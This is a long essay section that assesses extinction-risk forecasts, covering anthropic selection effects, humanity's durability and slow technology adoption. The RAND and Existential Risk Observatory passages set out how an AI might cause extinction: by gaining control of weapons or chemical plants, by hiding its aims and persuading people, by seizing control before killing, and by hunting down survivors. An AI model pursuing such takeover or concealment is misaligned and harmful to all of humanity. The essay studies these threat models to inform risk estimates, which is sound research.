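Both Laplace's rule and the natural limits assume a constant hazard rate. This is reasonable for natural extinction, because the fossil record suggests that many kinds of species face a roughly constant risk for as long as they exist. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also show that their limits still apply to the average rate over the whole period if the rate varied. But an average over 200,000 years can hide a recent rise. Suppose the yearly risk jumped to 1 in 1,000 in 1945. Humanity's chance of surviving all 200,000 years would then be only 7% lower than without the jump, so its survival is almost no evidence against such a jump.

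The superforecasters' forecasts show where they made this assumption. Hadshar reports their medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the differences between these medians give a rough yearly risk for each period.

| Implied yearly risk | 2022–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Nuclear weapons | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 220,000 | 1 in 78,000 |
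| AI | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Any cause | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 6,900 | 1 in 7,100 |

The natural risk is almost perfectly flat, as a constant hazard would be. The risks from nuclear weapons and AI rise steeply, and the total becomes more than ten times as high after 2030. (Subtracting one median from another gives only an approximation, and no individual need have held exactly these views.)

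In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) models such a rise in risk, with the yearly risk of a biological catastrophe jumping once people can design viruses deadlier than natural ones. Clancy then checks whether the XPT forecasts fit this pattern. Superforecasters gave a 0.25% chance that by 2030 an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period, and a 1.5% chance by 2050. For other pathogens they gave 0.5% and 1.69%. The implied yearly risk from engineered pathogens doubles after 2030, while the risk from the others hardly changes.

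### The chicken and the farmer

The main objection to reasoning from survival is that a record from before a danger existed is very weak evidence about that danger. Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) gives the classic example of a chicken that expects food from the man who has fed it every day of its life, and who finally wrings its neck. Nassim Nicholas Taleb's *The Black Swan* (2007) retells the story with a turkey before Thanksgiving. After 1,000 days of meals, Laplace's rule would put the turkey's chance of being killed the next day at 1 in 1,002, and because this estimate falls every day, it is lowest on the day the turkey is killed.

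The bird calculates correctly but wrongly assumes a constant hazard, when the farmer's plans depend on the bird's weight and the date. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that their own limits rest on a similar assumption, and apply them only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. To illustrate the problem, they quote John F. Kennedy's remark that the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in 1,000 ended in extinction, the lower of those odds would put the risk in 1962 at more than four times their near-certain limit.

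Even so, an old record can sometimes help in estimating a new danger. Natural disease is not new, although modern travel may spread it much further than before. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that anyone who puts the yearly risk of extinction from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have multiplied that risk by at least 14, or by as much as 870 if the tighter limit is right. The calculation does not rule out such an increase.

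Some dangers that seem new have existed all along. When people worried that a particle accelerator might make empty space collapse into a different state and destroy the Earth, the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied that cosmic rays already cause more violent collisions. The Earth and the Moon have survived these for about 4.5 billion years. The argument works only if the natural collisions would have caused the same disaster, and no natural process resembles nuclear war or advanced AI as closely as cosmic-ray collisions resemble those in an accelerator.

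Defenders of the outside view reply more broadly that humanity has survived new dangers as well as old ones. Nuclear weapons and many other feared inventions once had no safety record, so a forecaster can take new technologies as the reference class and note that none of them has ended humanity. This avoids the chicken's mistake of assuming that the future will contain only familiar hazards.

The more cases there are, the lower the estimate this can support. If humanity had survived ten inventions that could have destroyed it, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1 in 12 chance of destroying it. Getting down to 1% takes 98 such inventions, or 49 with the Jeffreys prior. Few people could name that many without including some, like the steam engine, that never threatened to kill everyone. Counting nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens as survived also overstates the record, because both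 still exist and could still cause extinction.

On the other hand, a uniform prior gives the very first dangerous invention a 50% chance of ending humanity, which most people would think far too high. Someone who starts lower needs fewer cases. The reply therefore has some force, but mostly for a forecaster who already believes that new technologies rarely threaten the whole species and that the next one will be like the others. (Which past cases AI resembles is a separate problem.)

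The chicken could also have seen the danger in time by using a better reference class, the record of previous chickens on the same farm. Humanity has no such record of other humanities.

### Could anyone have observed a past extinction?

Another reason to distrust the record, which would apply even if hazards never changed, is that nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species. Everyone who studies the past will find that their ancestors survived, whether the risk was tiny or they were extremely lucky. This bias is called an observer selection effect, and it arises because only some histories leave observers.

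Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people underestimate the risk of deadly natural disasters because they can only look back on a past that humanity survived. In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets in that situation, about 500 would have no eruption. The other 500 would have one, and people would survive on only 50 of them. Of the 550 planets still inhabited, 50, or one in 11, would have an eruption in their past. Inhabitants who took one in 11 as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

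The bias grows as the disaster gets deadlier. If nobody could survive a certain kind of disaster, no inhabited planet would have one in its past, however common such disasters were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people "should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to destroy humanity. They reject Hut and Rees's argument about particle accelerators because a collapse of empty space would leave nobody to notice it. They call the unobservable part of history the anthropic shadow.

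They do not think it affects every estimate equally. It is worst for dangers that people judge mainly from traces on Earth, such as old craters and volcanic ash. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a close encounter with another star by observing nearby stars, which does not depend on what has happened to the Earth. For particle accelerators, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom avoided the problem by using the ages of planets. If some process often destroyed whole regions of space, observers would tend to live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their calculation puts the rate of such events in our galaxy below one in a billion years.

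Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the bias does not exist. Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors of a dangerous planet tend to find few disasters in their past. But long survival is also evidence that the planet is not dangerous, and the two effects cancel out when a forecaster accounts for both.

A small example shows the cancelling. Suppose people know that each eruption leaves a 10% chance of survival, and they find that their planet has had one eruption in 11 periods. They want to judge whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

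- Their survival favours 1 in 11 by about 280 to 1, because hardly any planets with such frequent eruptions would still have inhabitants.
- Among planets where people did survive, a history with just one eruption favours 1 in 2 by about 4 to 1. The anthropic shadow argument relies on this effect.
- Together these favour 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1.

The final ratio is the same as they would get for a harmless coin that had landed heads once in 11 flips. In this example, the historical frequency is a good guide to the real one. According to Thomas, the shadow argument includes the second effect but omits the first.

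Humanity's survival for 200,000 years is evidence that extinction is rare, because people would be much less likely to have lasted that long if it were common. The shadow argument against this is appealing because it resembles familiar cases of biased sampling. Someone who fishes with a net full of six-inch holes will catch no small fish, whether or not the pond has any. Thomas accepts this, but asks how the net came to have holes of that size. If its maker had designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes would be evidence that there were no small fish. Similarly, the fact that people still exist is evidence about the risk of extinction, even though they could not have found an extinction in their past.

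Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth and whose existence never depended on what happened there. She can treat the Earth's long survival as evidence that the risk is low. Jack, who lives on the Earth, knows everything she knows about its history. The only relevant difference is that he can say "I am Jack" and she can say "I am Jill", and Thomas sees no reason why that should change anyone's estimate of the risk from volcanoes.

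Thomas's argument depends on the disputed assumption that people in ordinary circumstances should match their confidence to the known chances, without adjusting it for how many observers each outcome would produce. This assumption conflicts with some theories of observer selection. But rejecting it has a serious drawback, because even an ordinary bet on a coin could then depend on how many people would exist if it landed heads. On balance Thomas has the better argument, particularly since the original argument includes no reason why survival itself should not count as evidence.

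### What selection effects do to the base rate

If Ćirković and colleagues are right, the 200,000-year record cannot put any limit on the probability of natural events that would certainly kill everyone. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take a middle position. They worried that a species might need a long time to develop language and science, so that only species that had already survived a long time could study their own past. They tested several models of this bias. When scientific observation could begin by chance at any time, correcting for the bias raised their limits by less than a factor of two. The yearly risk was then almost certainly below about 1 in 12,000, and probably below about 1 in 53,000.

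The correction became severe only in models where science could almost never arrive early. In the extreme case, science always takes almost 200,000 years to arrive, so the survival record gives no information about the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found such models implausible. The timing was probably not fixed, since some African communities were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

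Thomas thinks the original limits of 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 87,000 needed no correction, even in the extreme case where science takes 200,000 years to develop. If people have science, then humanity has lasted at least that long, which is still evidence of a low extinction rate.

*A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin, 2022) accepts the anthropic shadow but finds its direct effect modest. The Earth's habitable future might be 10 to 100 times shorter than it looks, which still leaves millions of years. But the paper also argues that people are more likely to live in a world where a natural catastrophe is long overdue and a small human action could set it off. The shadow would then raise the risk from human activity as well as from nature. This conclusion depends on the selection effect being real, and if Thomas is right, the Earth's long survival is evidence against such a fragile world.

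The dispute makes little difference to estimates of extinction by 2100. Even if the natural risk were ten times the superforecasters' estimate, it would be 0.043%, less than a twentieth of their estimate of the total risk. The years since 1945 have the same selection problem, since nobody would be here to record a nuclear war that killed everyone. But even without this bias, surviving those 77 years would favor a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 over one of 1 in 100 by a factor of only about 2. Forecasters would therefore lose very little evidence by discarding those years as biased, and would need some other reason to think the risk is low even if they kept them.

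## How strong is the argument that humanity is hard to wipe out?

The survival record cannot by itself justify a low estimate for a new danger, so many forecasters add the causal claim that humanity is very hard to wipe out. People who say this often treat three different claims as one: that states last, that world civilisation lasts, and that some humans would survive almost anything. A dynasty can fall while its civilisation carries on, and civilisation could fall while millions of people live on as farmers. Only the third claim bears directly on the XPT's extinction question.

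### How long states last

States end fairly often. The Santa Fe Institute's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023) reports that the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues examined 324 premodern states from five millennia using survival analysis, a method for studying how the risk of death changes with age. A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off, so a few states lasted much longer than the rest. A person's risk of dying, by comparison, doubles every six or seven years after infancy. Chinese dynasties of the past two thousand years lasted at most about 300 years.

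The main data came from Luke Kemp's *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*. According to the website Resilience, a separate collection of 291 polities gave similar results, whereas an earlier study of 42 empires had found that an empire's age did not affect its risk of ending. The larger samples make it more likely that this risk rises with age, but neither study found that it falls.

Size may not protect states. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates the agrarian states of the Old World. In the simulation, very large empires did not last correspondingly long. Few rivals were strong enough to annex them, but all of the largest collapsed from within as growing populations filled the available elite positions. The states that formed after such a collapse lasted only about 200 years.

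At a steady yearly chance of 1 in 200, a state that existed in 2022 would have about a one-in-three chance of ending by 2100. Modern states may well do better, but how long states last is still a poor basis for a low estimate of human extinction. It doesn't support a high estimate either, because a people rarely died out when their state ended. Usually a conqueror or a new dynasty went on to rule much the same population.

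People who think humanity is hard to wipe out often also believe that institutions will notice a danger and control it, and the record of past societies matters more for that second belief. Tim Lenton, one of Scheffer's co-authors, points out that some past societies came through crises and lasted much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process". This weakens the case for expecting institutions to cope with whatever comes while staying much as they are.

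### Recovery after great losses

The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people in about five years from 1347. Kingdoms, towns and the Church kept working, surviving labourers earned higher wages, and the population returned to its old size within about two centuries. Recovery from the world wars was much faster. West Germany and Japan were in ruins in 1945, but by the late 1950s both were producing more than before the war. Heavy losses therefore don't always set off a spiral in which each failure causes the next.

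But neither case comes very close to the disasters that forecasters have in mind. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, and the XPT counts only losses above 10% as a catastrophe. The Black Death killed a far larger share of Europeans, but most Europeans then lived among people who grew their own food. Many people today would go hungry if distant supplies of fuel, fertiliser and electricity stopped. West Germany and Japan also had help from the United States, which came out of the war richer than it went in and sent both countries food and money.

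A global collapse might leave no unaffected society to preserve knowledge. When the western Roman Empire fell, scholars in Constantinople and later in Baghdad preserved much of its learning. Today's world economy is a single connected system, so forecasters have only one case to study, and it has lasted about 250 years without failing. With such a short record and no failures, their estimates depend largely on their priors. Being connected also has advantages, since libraries and computers hold millions of copies of what people know, and trade can relieve shortages as well as spread them. Nobody knows whether these advantages would outweigh the risks if half of humanity died.

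### Dispersal and ancient bottlenecks

The claim that some humans would survive has better support. People live in deserts, rainforests and the Arctic, and can eat very different foods, so no local disaster can reach them all. A wide range does not guarantee survival, since *Homo erectus* spread from Africa to Java and the Neanderthals from Spain to Siberia, and both died out, but their populations were tiny compared with today's eight billion people.

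Forecasters might use genetic evidence to estimate how few people humanity needs to survive. Any two copies of a gene descend from a single copy in some ancestor, and the smaller the population, the sooner those lines of descent meet when traced back in time. If unusually many lines in living people's DNA meet in the same period, the population was probably small then. Using this reasoning, Wangjie Hu and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that humanity's ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that level for more than 100,000 years. Other geneticists argue that the method itself may produce the pattern, and that histories without a population crash fit the same genomes about as well.

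If the crash did happen, a small population of foragers survived for thousands of generations, which suggests that a few thousand survivors of a modern disaster could rebuild the species. Including children and others who did not breed, the foragers may have numbered close to 5,000, the threshold below which the XPT counts humanity as extinct. But the crash would also mean that our ancestors nearly died out even though technology played no part. In either case, the bottleneck is weak evidence about new dangers.

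### What would have to reach the last survivors?

A disaster would have to kill all but one in 1.6 million people to bring a population of eight billion below the XPT's threshold of 5,000. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, writes that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people.

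Skeptics in the adversarial collaboration named places where survivors might be. Rosenberg and colleagues quote Claire on Iqaluit, a town of nearly 10,000 in Arctic Canada that has no road to the outside. Ike pointed to Papua New Guinea, where about three-quarters of the population live at subsistence level in the countryside. Together with the examples from the XPT teams, these give some idea of the margin:

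| Group | People | Share that would have to die for this group alone to fall below 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontacted peoples | 10,000 | 50% |
| Survivors of a disease that kills 99.99% | 800,000 | 99.4% |
| People of the Sahara | 2 million | 99.75% |
| Rural Papua New Guineans living at subsistence level | 7 million | 99.93% |

Iqaluit is a weaker example than it looks. Its fuel and much of its food arrive by ship and plane, so a disaster elsewhere could do great harm there without reaching the town. The rural villages of Papua New Guinea feed themselves but have more contact with their neighbours. Uncontacted peoples are both isolated and self-sufficient, but there are few of them.

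Dispersal helps most when the fates of different groups are independent. Suppose a disaster leaves 100 isolated communities, each with a 90% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all 100 die out is about 1 in 38,000. If they all survive or die out together because of a single change in the air or the climate, that chance is 90%, the same as for a single community.

Most accidental disasters would spare some groups. An infection travels with people, so it reaches the least-visited places last, and it slows down as its hosts die or hide. Ike thought communications were good enough to give some people time to isolate themselves. In a nuclear war, the combatants would aim at cities and military bases. Gus, another skeptic, thought an all-out war with current stockpiles was highly likely to kill 60% of humanity but unlikely to kill 99.99%.

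Such disasters also tend to become less deadly as the number of survivors falls. Someone trying to kill the survivors could instead put more effort into finding each one who remained.

### RAND's attempt to prove the claim wrong

Vermeer's team at RAND tested the argument in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then tried to refute this by examining three means an AI might use: nuclear war, disease and climate change. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse with survivors as extinction.

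They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter and have a chance to rebuild.

The team found disease harder to dismiss and thought an engineered pandemic could be a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle they saw was that some communities would isolate themselves, so an AI would have to find another way to reach them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as concluding that the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility".

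The most troubling result concerned climate change. Ordinary warming from carbon dioxide would leave some places habitable, if only near the poles. But the team concluded that someone could make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people by deliberately producing enough of certain far more powerful greenhouse gases. The report calls this a "true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of its hypothesis, though it says it is unclear what AI would contribute.

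In all three cases an AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintained it had died.

Vermeer concluded that causing human extinction would be immensely hard and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. He also thought someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

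This supports a fairly limited version of the durability argument. The hypothesis was easy to defend because only a conclusive threat could refute it, yet the team still left two of the three routes open. "Very hard" also doesn't imply a particular probability. The team gave none, and doubted that such estimates were much use to policymakers. The difficulty of causing extinction depends on who attempts it, and some of the obstacles reflect present technology. Today, for example, the power stations and data centres that AI needs would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. An AI with capable robots might be able to keep them running.

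The report also notes that an attacker could combine methods, so no single method would have to kill everyone. It warns that a small remnant of humanity would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The collapse of civilisation could therefore lead to extinction later, even if many people initially survived.

### Gaining control before killing anyone

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that RAND studied the wrong task. Conquerors usually show enough strength to make resistance look pointless, rather than killing everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. An AI that gained control of humanity in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and at any speed.

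The later history of the Netherlands is stronger evidence for this than the surrender. Once the Germans controlled the country's police and population registers, they murdered about three-quarters of its Jews. Killing people scattered through a population is much easier for someone who already governs it.

One reader replied that losing control would not make nuclear weapons deadlier, and that RAND had deliberately studied only ways of killing people. That is a fair defence of the study, but a forecaster has to consider every route to extinction. The objection to the study is somewhat weaker when the forecast has a deadline. If an AI took control in 2090 and humanity died out over the next three centuries, that would not count as extinction by 2100 under the XPT's definition.

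### Pursuit and side effects

An advanced AI might look for survivors and change its methods when some people escape, which plagues and asteroids do not do. Blake, a skeptic, doubted that an AI would bother, and asked who in their right mind would hunt down every last cockroach on Earth. Nobody has tried to do that, and most cockroaches live nowhere near people.

People have done something similar to smallpox, however. From 1967 the World Health Organization led a campaign in which health workers traced outbreaks, vaccinated people around each case and changed tactics where the disease persisted. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Smallpox had infected people all over the world, but an organised group with a strong reason to eradicate it still succeeded. Rats and mosquitoes have survived many such efforts, so pursuit does not always work. Blake's argument is mainly about motive,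 and it gives little indication of what would happen if an AI did see scattered humans as a threat.

An AI might also kill people without pursuing them. Riley, a concerned participant, expected a badly misaligned AI to take over humanity's energy and materials and build on a scale that would kill people as a side effect. Wesley, also in the concerned group, asked Blake to imagine that a far more intelligent species appeared on Earth that breathed carbon dioxide, found oxygen poisonous and simply wanted a different atmosphere. If Blake still thought people would survive because they were hard to kill, the two disagreed about how durable humanity is; otherwise, they disagreed about whether AI would ever resemble such a species.

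Blake did not choose between these. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving most of the probability for countless unforeseen outcomes, and Blake agreed that this might be fair. Wesley then asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" Wesley saw no obvious reason why people should end up fine in nearly all of those outcomes, and said that most random arrangements of the universe's atoms would contain no humans. The random universe is a poor comparison, because the future starts from a world with eight billion people who will try to stay alive. But Wesley is right that uncertainty alone does not favour survival, so a forecaster who relies on complexity still needs a reason to think that most unforeseen outcomes would leave people alive.

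In RAND's climate scenario, as in Wesley's example, isolation would not protect remote survivors, because they would breathe the same air and live in the same climate as everyone else. People could also become less dispersed before any attack. Pascal, another concerned participant, imagined an AI that first made itself popular and oversaw years of very fast growth. By the end, few people would live anywhere inaccessible, and the AI would know where to find them.

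### Which versions of the durability prior survive?

The argument is strong for natural disasters, ordinary pandemics and nuclear war, because none of these would target the last survivors. A forecaster can reasonably believe that even a terrible catastrophe of this kind would probably stop far short of extinction. The argument is much weaker for a capable opponent that wants everyone dead, and it has almost no force for a change that makes the whole planet uninhabitable. A forecaster who uses it to lower an estimate of extinction risk from AI must therefore already think that AI will lack the ability, the motive or the time to do such things before 2100.

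The XPT medians suggest that superforecasters did distinguish between dangers in this way. They expected about one AI catastrophe in six to end in extinction, a much larger share than for nuclear catastrophes. The AI experts' figures imply one in four, so the two groups had fairly similar views of how often an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. They disagreed much more about whether an AI catastrophe would happen, which the experts thought more than five times as likely. The remote-survivors argument can therefore explain a good part of the disagreement about nuclear extinction, but only a small part of that about extinction from AI.

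## Is slow change in technology and institutions a safe assumption?

Remote villages offer little protection against a highly capable AI that is trying to kill everyone, so a low estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 depends partly on such an AI arriving late or staying under control. Many skeptics expected this because they thought the world usually changes slowly. In their view, decades pass between the invention of a technology and its full effect on society, and governments, companies and the public notice a danger and act before the harm becomes total.

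Institutions can respond too late to a technology that spreads slowly and still keep up with one that develops quickly. Leaded petrol spread over decades, and public health experts warned about it in the 1920s, but the last country to sell it for cars didn't stop until 2021. Gene splicing developed much faster. Biologists first moved genes between species in 1973, called for a pause on the riskiest experiments the next year, and were working under US government guidelines by 1976.

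Slow diffusion also protects people only from dangers that grow as a technology spreads, not from a system that could do enormous harm from a single laboratory.

### Adoption lags cannot explain 2450

Both groups in the adversarial collaboration thought AI would very probably outperform people at most economically relevant work by 2100. They differed on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, which Rosenberg and colleagues defined as AI having at least as much power relative to people as people had relative to other species in 2023. The skeptics' median date was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group, and three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

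The skeptics therefore seem to have expected a gap of at least 350 years between AI outperforming people and AI displacing them. Ordinary adoption lags are much shorter. Electricity, a standard example of slow adoption, took about 40 years to transform American factories. The same lag starting in 2100 would end in 2140.

The skeptics' other expectations help explain the remaining three centuries. Some thought AI would stay a tool, with effects like those of the internet. Others thought human institutions or other AIs would keep it in check, or that people and machines would gradually merge. The 2450 date therefore depends less on how fast AI spreads than on whether people keep control of it.

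Their reasons for expecting slow change before 2100 vary in strength. Several appealed to Moravec's paradox, the observation that abstract reasoning has been easier to automate than the physical skills of small children. An AI without good robots would have more difficulty controlling physical resources. Flint, a skeptic, listed AI's need for a large physical presence among the best arguments for skepticism. Yet Flint also gave a 75% chance that by 2030 an AI with a suitable robot body could assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, and said this would not change their 1.1% estimate of existential catastrophe.

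The skeptics also expected a long tail of tasks that only people could do. To see how much this might limit growth, suppose AI takes over 95% of all work, the other 5% still needs people, and the economy needs every task in fixed proportions. Once all workers have moved into the remaining 5%, they can support 20 times as much output. Output grows by 16% a year if the move takes 20 years, and by 3% a year, which is roughly normal, if it takes a century. This ignores shortages of energy and machines, which would slow growth further. The long tail therefore supports a forecast of ordinary growth only if workers and companies also adjust slowly.

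The two groups' growth forecasts reflect this disagreement about speed. The skeptics gave a 2% chance that world growth would exceed 15% in at least one year by 2070, and the concerned group gave 43%. Spread evenly over the 47 years from 2023, those forecasts come to about 1 in 2,300 a year for the skeptics and 1 in 84 for the concerned group.

World economic growth has never passed 15%, but the world has had only about 250 years of industry. Based on that record, the continuous form of Laplace's rule gives a 16% chance of such growth by 2070. It would take about 2,300 years without such growth to lower the figure to the skeptics' 2%. Skeptics can fairly reply that growth has never even come close to 15%, which the rule doesn't take into account. Even so, their 2% relies on both the record and a belief that such growth is very hard to achieve.

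Fast growth is also an unreliable sign of danger. Of the 22 participants, ten said growth above 15% would raise their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Stella, a concerned participant, thought such growth would mean people had learned to control very powerful AI. A forecast of slow growth is therefore not by itself a reason to expect safety.

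### When "nothing changes" is a good forecast

Predicting no change works best over short periods. Suppose a major break with the past, such as a sudden acceleration in growth, has a 1% chance each year.

1. The chance of getting through one year without a break is 0.99.
2. The chance of getting through the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 78 times, or about 0.46.
3. The chance of at least one break by 2100 is therefore about 54%.

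If the chance of a break from slow change is 1% a year, someone who predicts "no break" every year would be right 99% of the time, but a prediction of no break by 2100 would probably be wrong. At 0.1% a year, the chance of a break by 2100 would be only 7.5%. Forecasters can tell these two rates apart when they have many comparable cases. If they watch 100 countries for ten years, they should see about ten breaks at the higher rate and one at the lower. But there is only one world economy, and ten years without a break would be likely at either rate.

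*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) provides rare evidence about forecasts over longer periods. Tetlock asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely each country on a list was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

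The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better. Specialists had a professional background in the subject, and generalists were the other participants. A rule that always predicts no change gets a score equal to the share of cases that changed.

| Average error | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status: "no change" rule | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Nuclear status: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
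| Nuclear status: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Borders: "no change" rule | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the rule did as well as the specialists over five years, but its error over 25 years was more than twice theirs. Over that longer period, the specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not. On borders, both groups beat the rule over every period, but the specialists had no advantage over the other group.

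In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), Tetlock and colleagues adopt the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that specialist knowledge helps most when an event has fairly regular causes that outsiders don't easily see. For example, a state needs both the means and a motive to build a nuclear bomb, whereas borders change for many local reasons. Long-range forecasting is possible for some subjects, but people who do it well look for the causes of change instead of assuming that things will stay the same.

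The study gives only limited support to the assumption that the world changes slowly. Only 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change within 25 years, but Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly. The rates also depended on which countries the researchers included, since adding Iceland and Fiji would have made nuclear proliferation look rarer. The samples were small, and participants spent only about a minute on each country. The researchers describe the questions as easy and the period as placid.

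They also found that people tended to underestimate how risk builds up over time. Most forecasters who gave at least a 10% chance of change within five years gave lower probabilities for 10 and 25 years than a constant yearly risk would imply. A superforecaster who made the same mistake would underestimate the chance of a break by 2100, although nobody has tested superforecasters on this over such long periods.

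People who predict quiet score well in a quiet period, whether or not they judged the risk correctly. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave an 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, while the others gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, nobody can know whether the true risk was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, there was a 28% chance of reaching 2022 without a nuclear attack. The specialists also gave a 40% chance of nuclear use within 100 years, so they did not expect the quiet to last indefinitely.

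### The record of slow adoption

The history of technology better supports the slow-diffusion claim. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the century, according to the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). They took about two more decades to reach half. Factory owners had arranged their machines around shafts and belts driven by one large steam engine, and replacing the engine with one large motor saved little. The main gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the buildings.

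Economic growth has also been steady in some rich countries. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, even as electricity, cars, computers and the internet arrived. This is good evidence that another important invention need not speed up growth sharply. But growth might have slowed without these inventions, so the steady rate doesn't show that they made little difference.

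The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this kind of history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because every stage of adoption takes time. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, a company must first turn a new language model into a useful tool for legal research, and then law firms must adopt the tool widely.

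Real-world conditions cause some of the delay. Prospect magazine reports that Narayanan and Kapoor studied attempts to use AI to predict sepsis and other conditions in hospitals, where the systems often failed in critical situations. Self-driving cars took longer than expected partly because drivers meet so many unusual events, such as a box falling off a lorry, and an AI must learn each one from many examples.

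Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says their forecast does not depend on AI progress stalling. They think that even an AI that improved its own design would face obstacles outside the technology, such as regulations and the habits of large organisations. Air traffic control, for instance, still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

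Figures on AI use partly support them. In 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day. In the third quarter of 2025, the polling company Gallup found that about 45% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only about 10% used it daily.

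The thinking models also show how suddenly an obstacle can disappear. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to think at length, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of such models rose dramatically. Users did not have to learn a new skill or change their habits. A company can improve an AI service for all its customers overnight, without the new wiring or machinery that many earlier technologies needed. Reorganising a hospital or a factory around AI will still take longer.

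*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from gradual effects to the conclusion that AI resembles earlier technologies. A technology can spread gradually at first and still be different in kind from earlier ones. This objection matters more for extinction than for economic growth. A law firm that takes 20 years to adopt AI delays the benefits of legal AI, but it doesn't delay an accident at the company that develops the model.

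Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also covers a shorter period than the extinction forecasts. They decline to describe what would follow the advanced AI they have in mind. They compare this to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been useful to prepare for an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They accept that their whole thesis could be wrong, and think this more likely if AI begins to improve itself. Their argument gives forecasters good reason to expect slow economic change over the next few decades, but much less guidance about 2100.

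### Breaks in the record

Steady American growth began after the largest known break in economic history. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew by about 0.2% a year between 1000 and 1820, and by about 2% a year between 1870 and 1913. That is a tenfold increase in the growth rate, whereas a rise from today's roughly 3% to 15% would be fivefold. Someone in 1750 who expected growth to continue at the rate of earlier centuries would eventually have been badly wrong.

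But the change took more than a century. World growth was still below 1% a year in the middle of the 19th century, so someone in 1750 would have been roughly right to predict slow growth for the next 78 years. The Industrial Revolution is therefore strong evidence that growth can change permanently, but weaker evidence that it can change within a few years.

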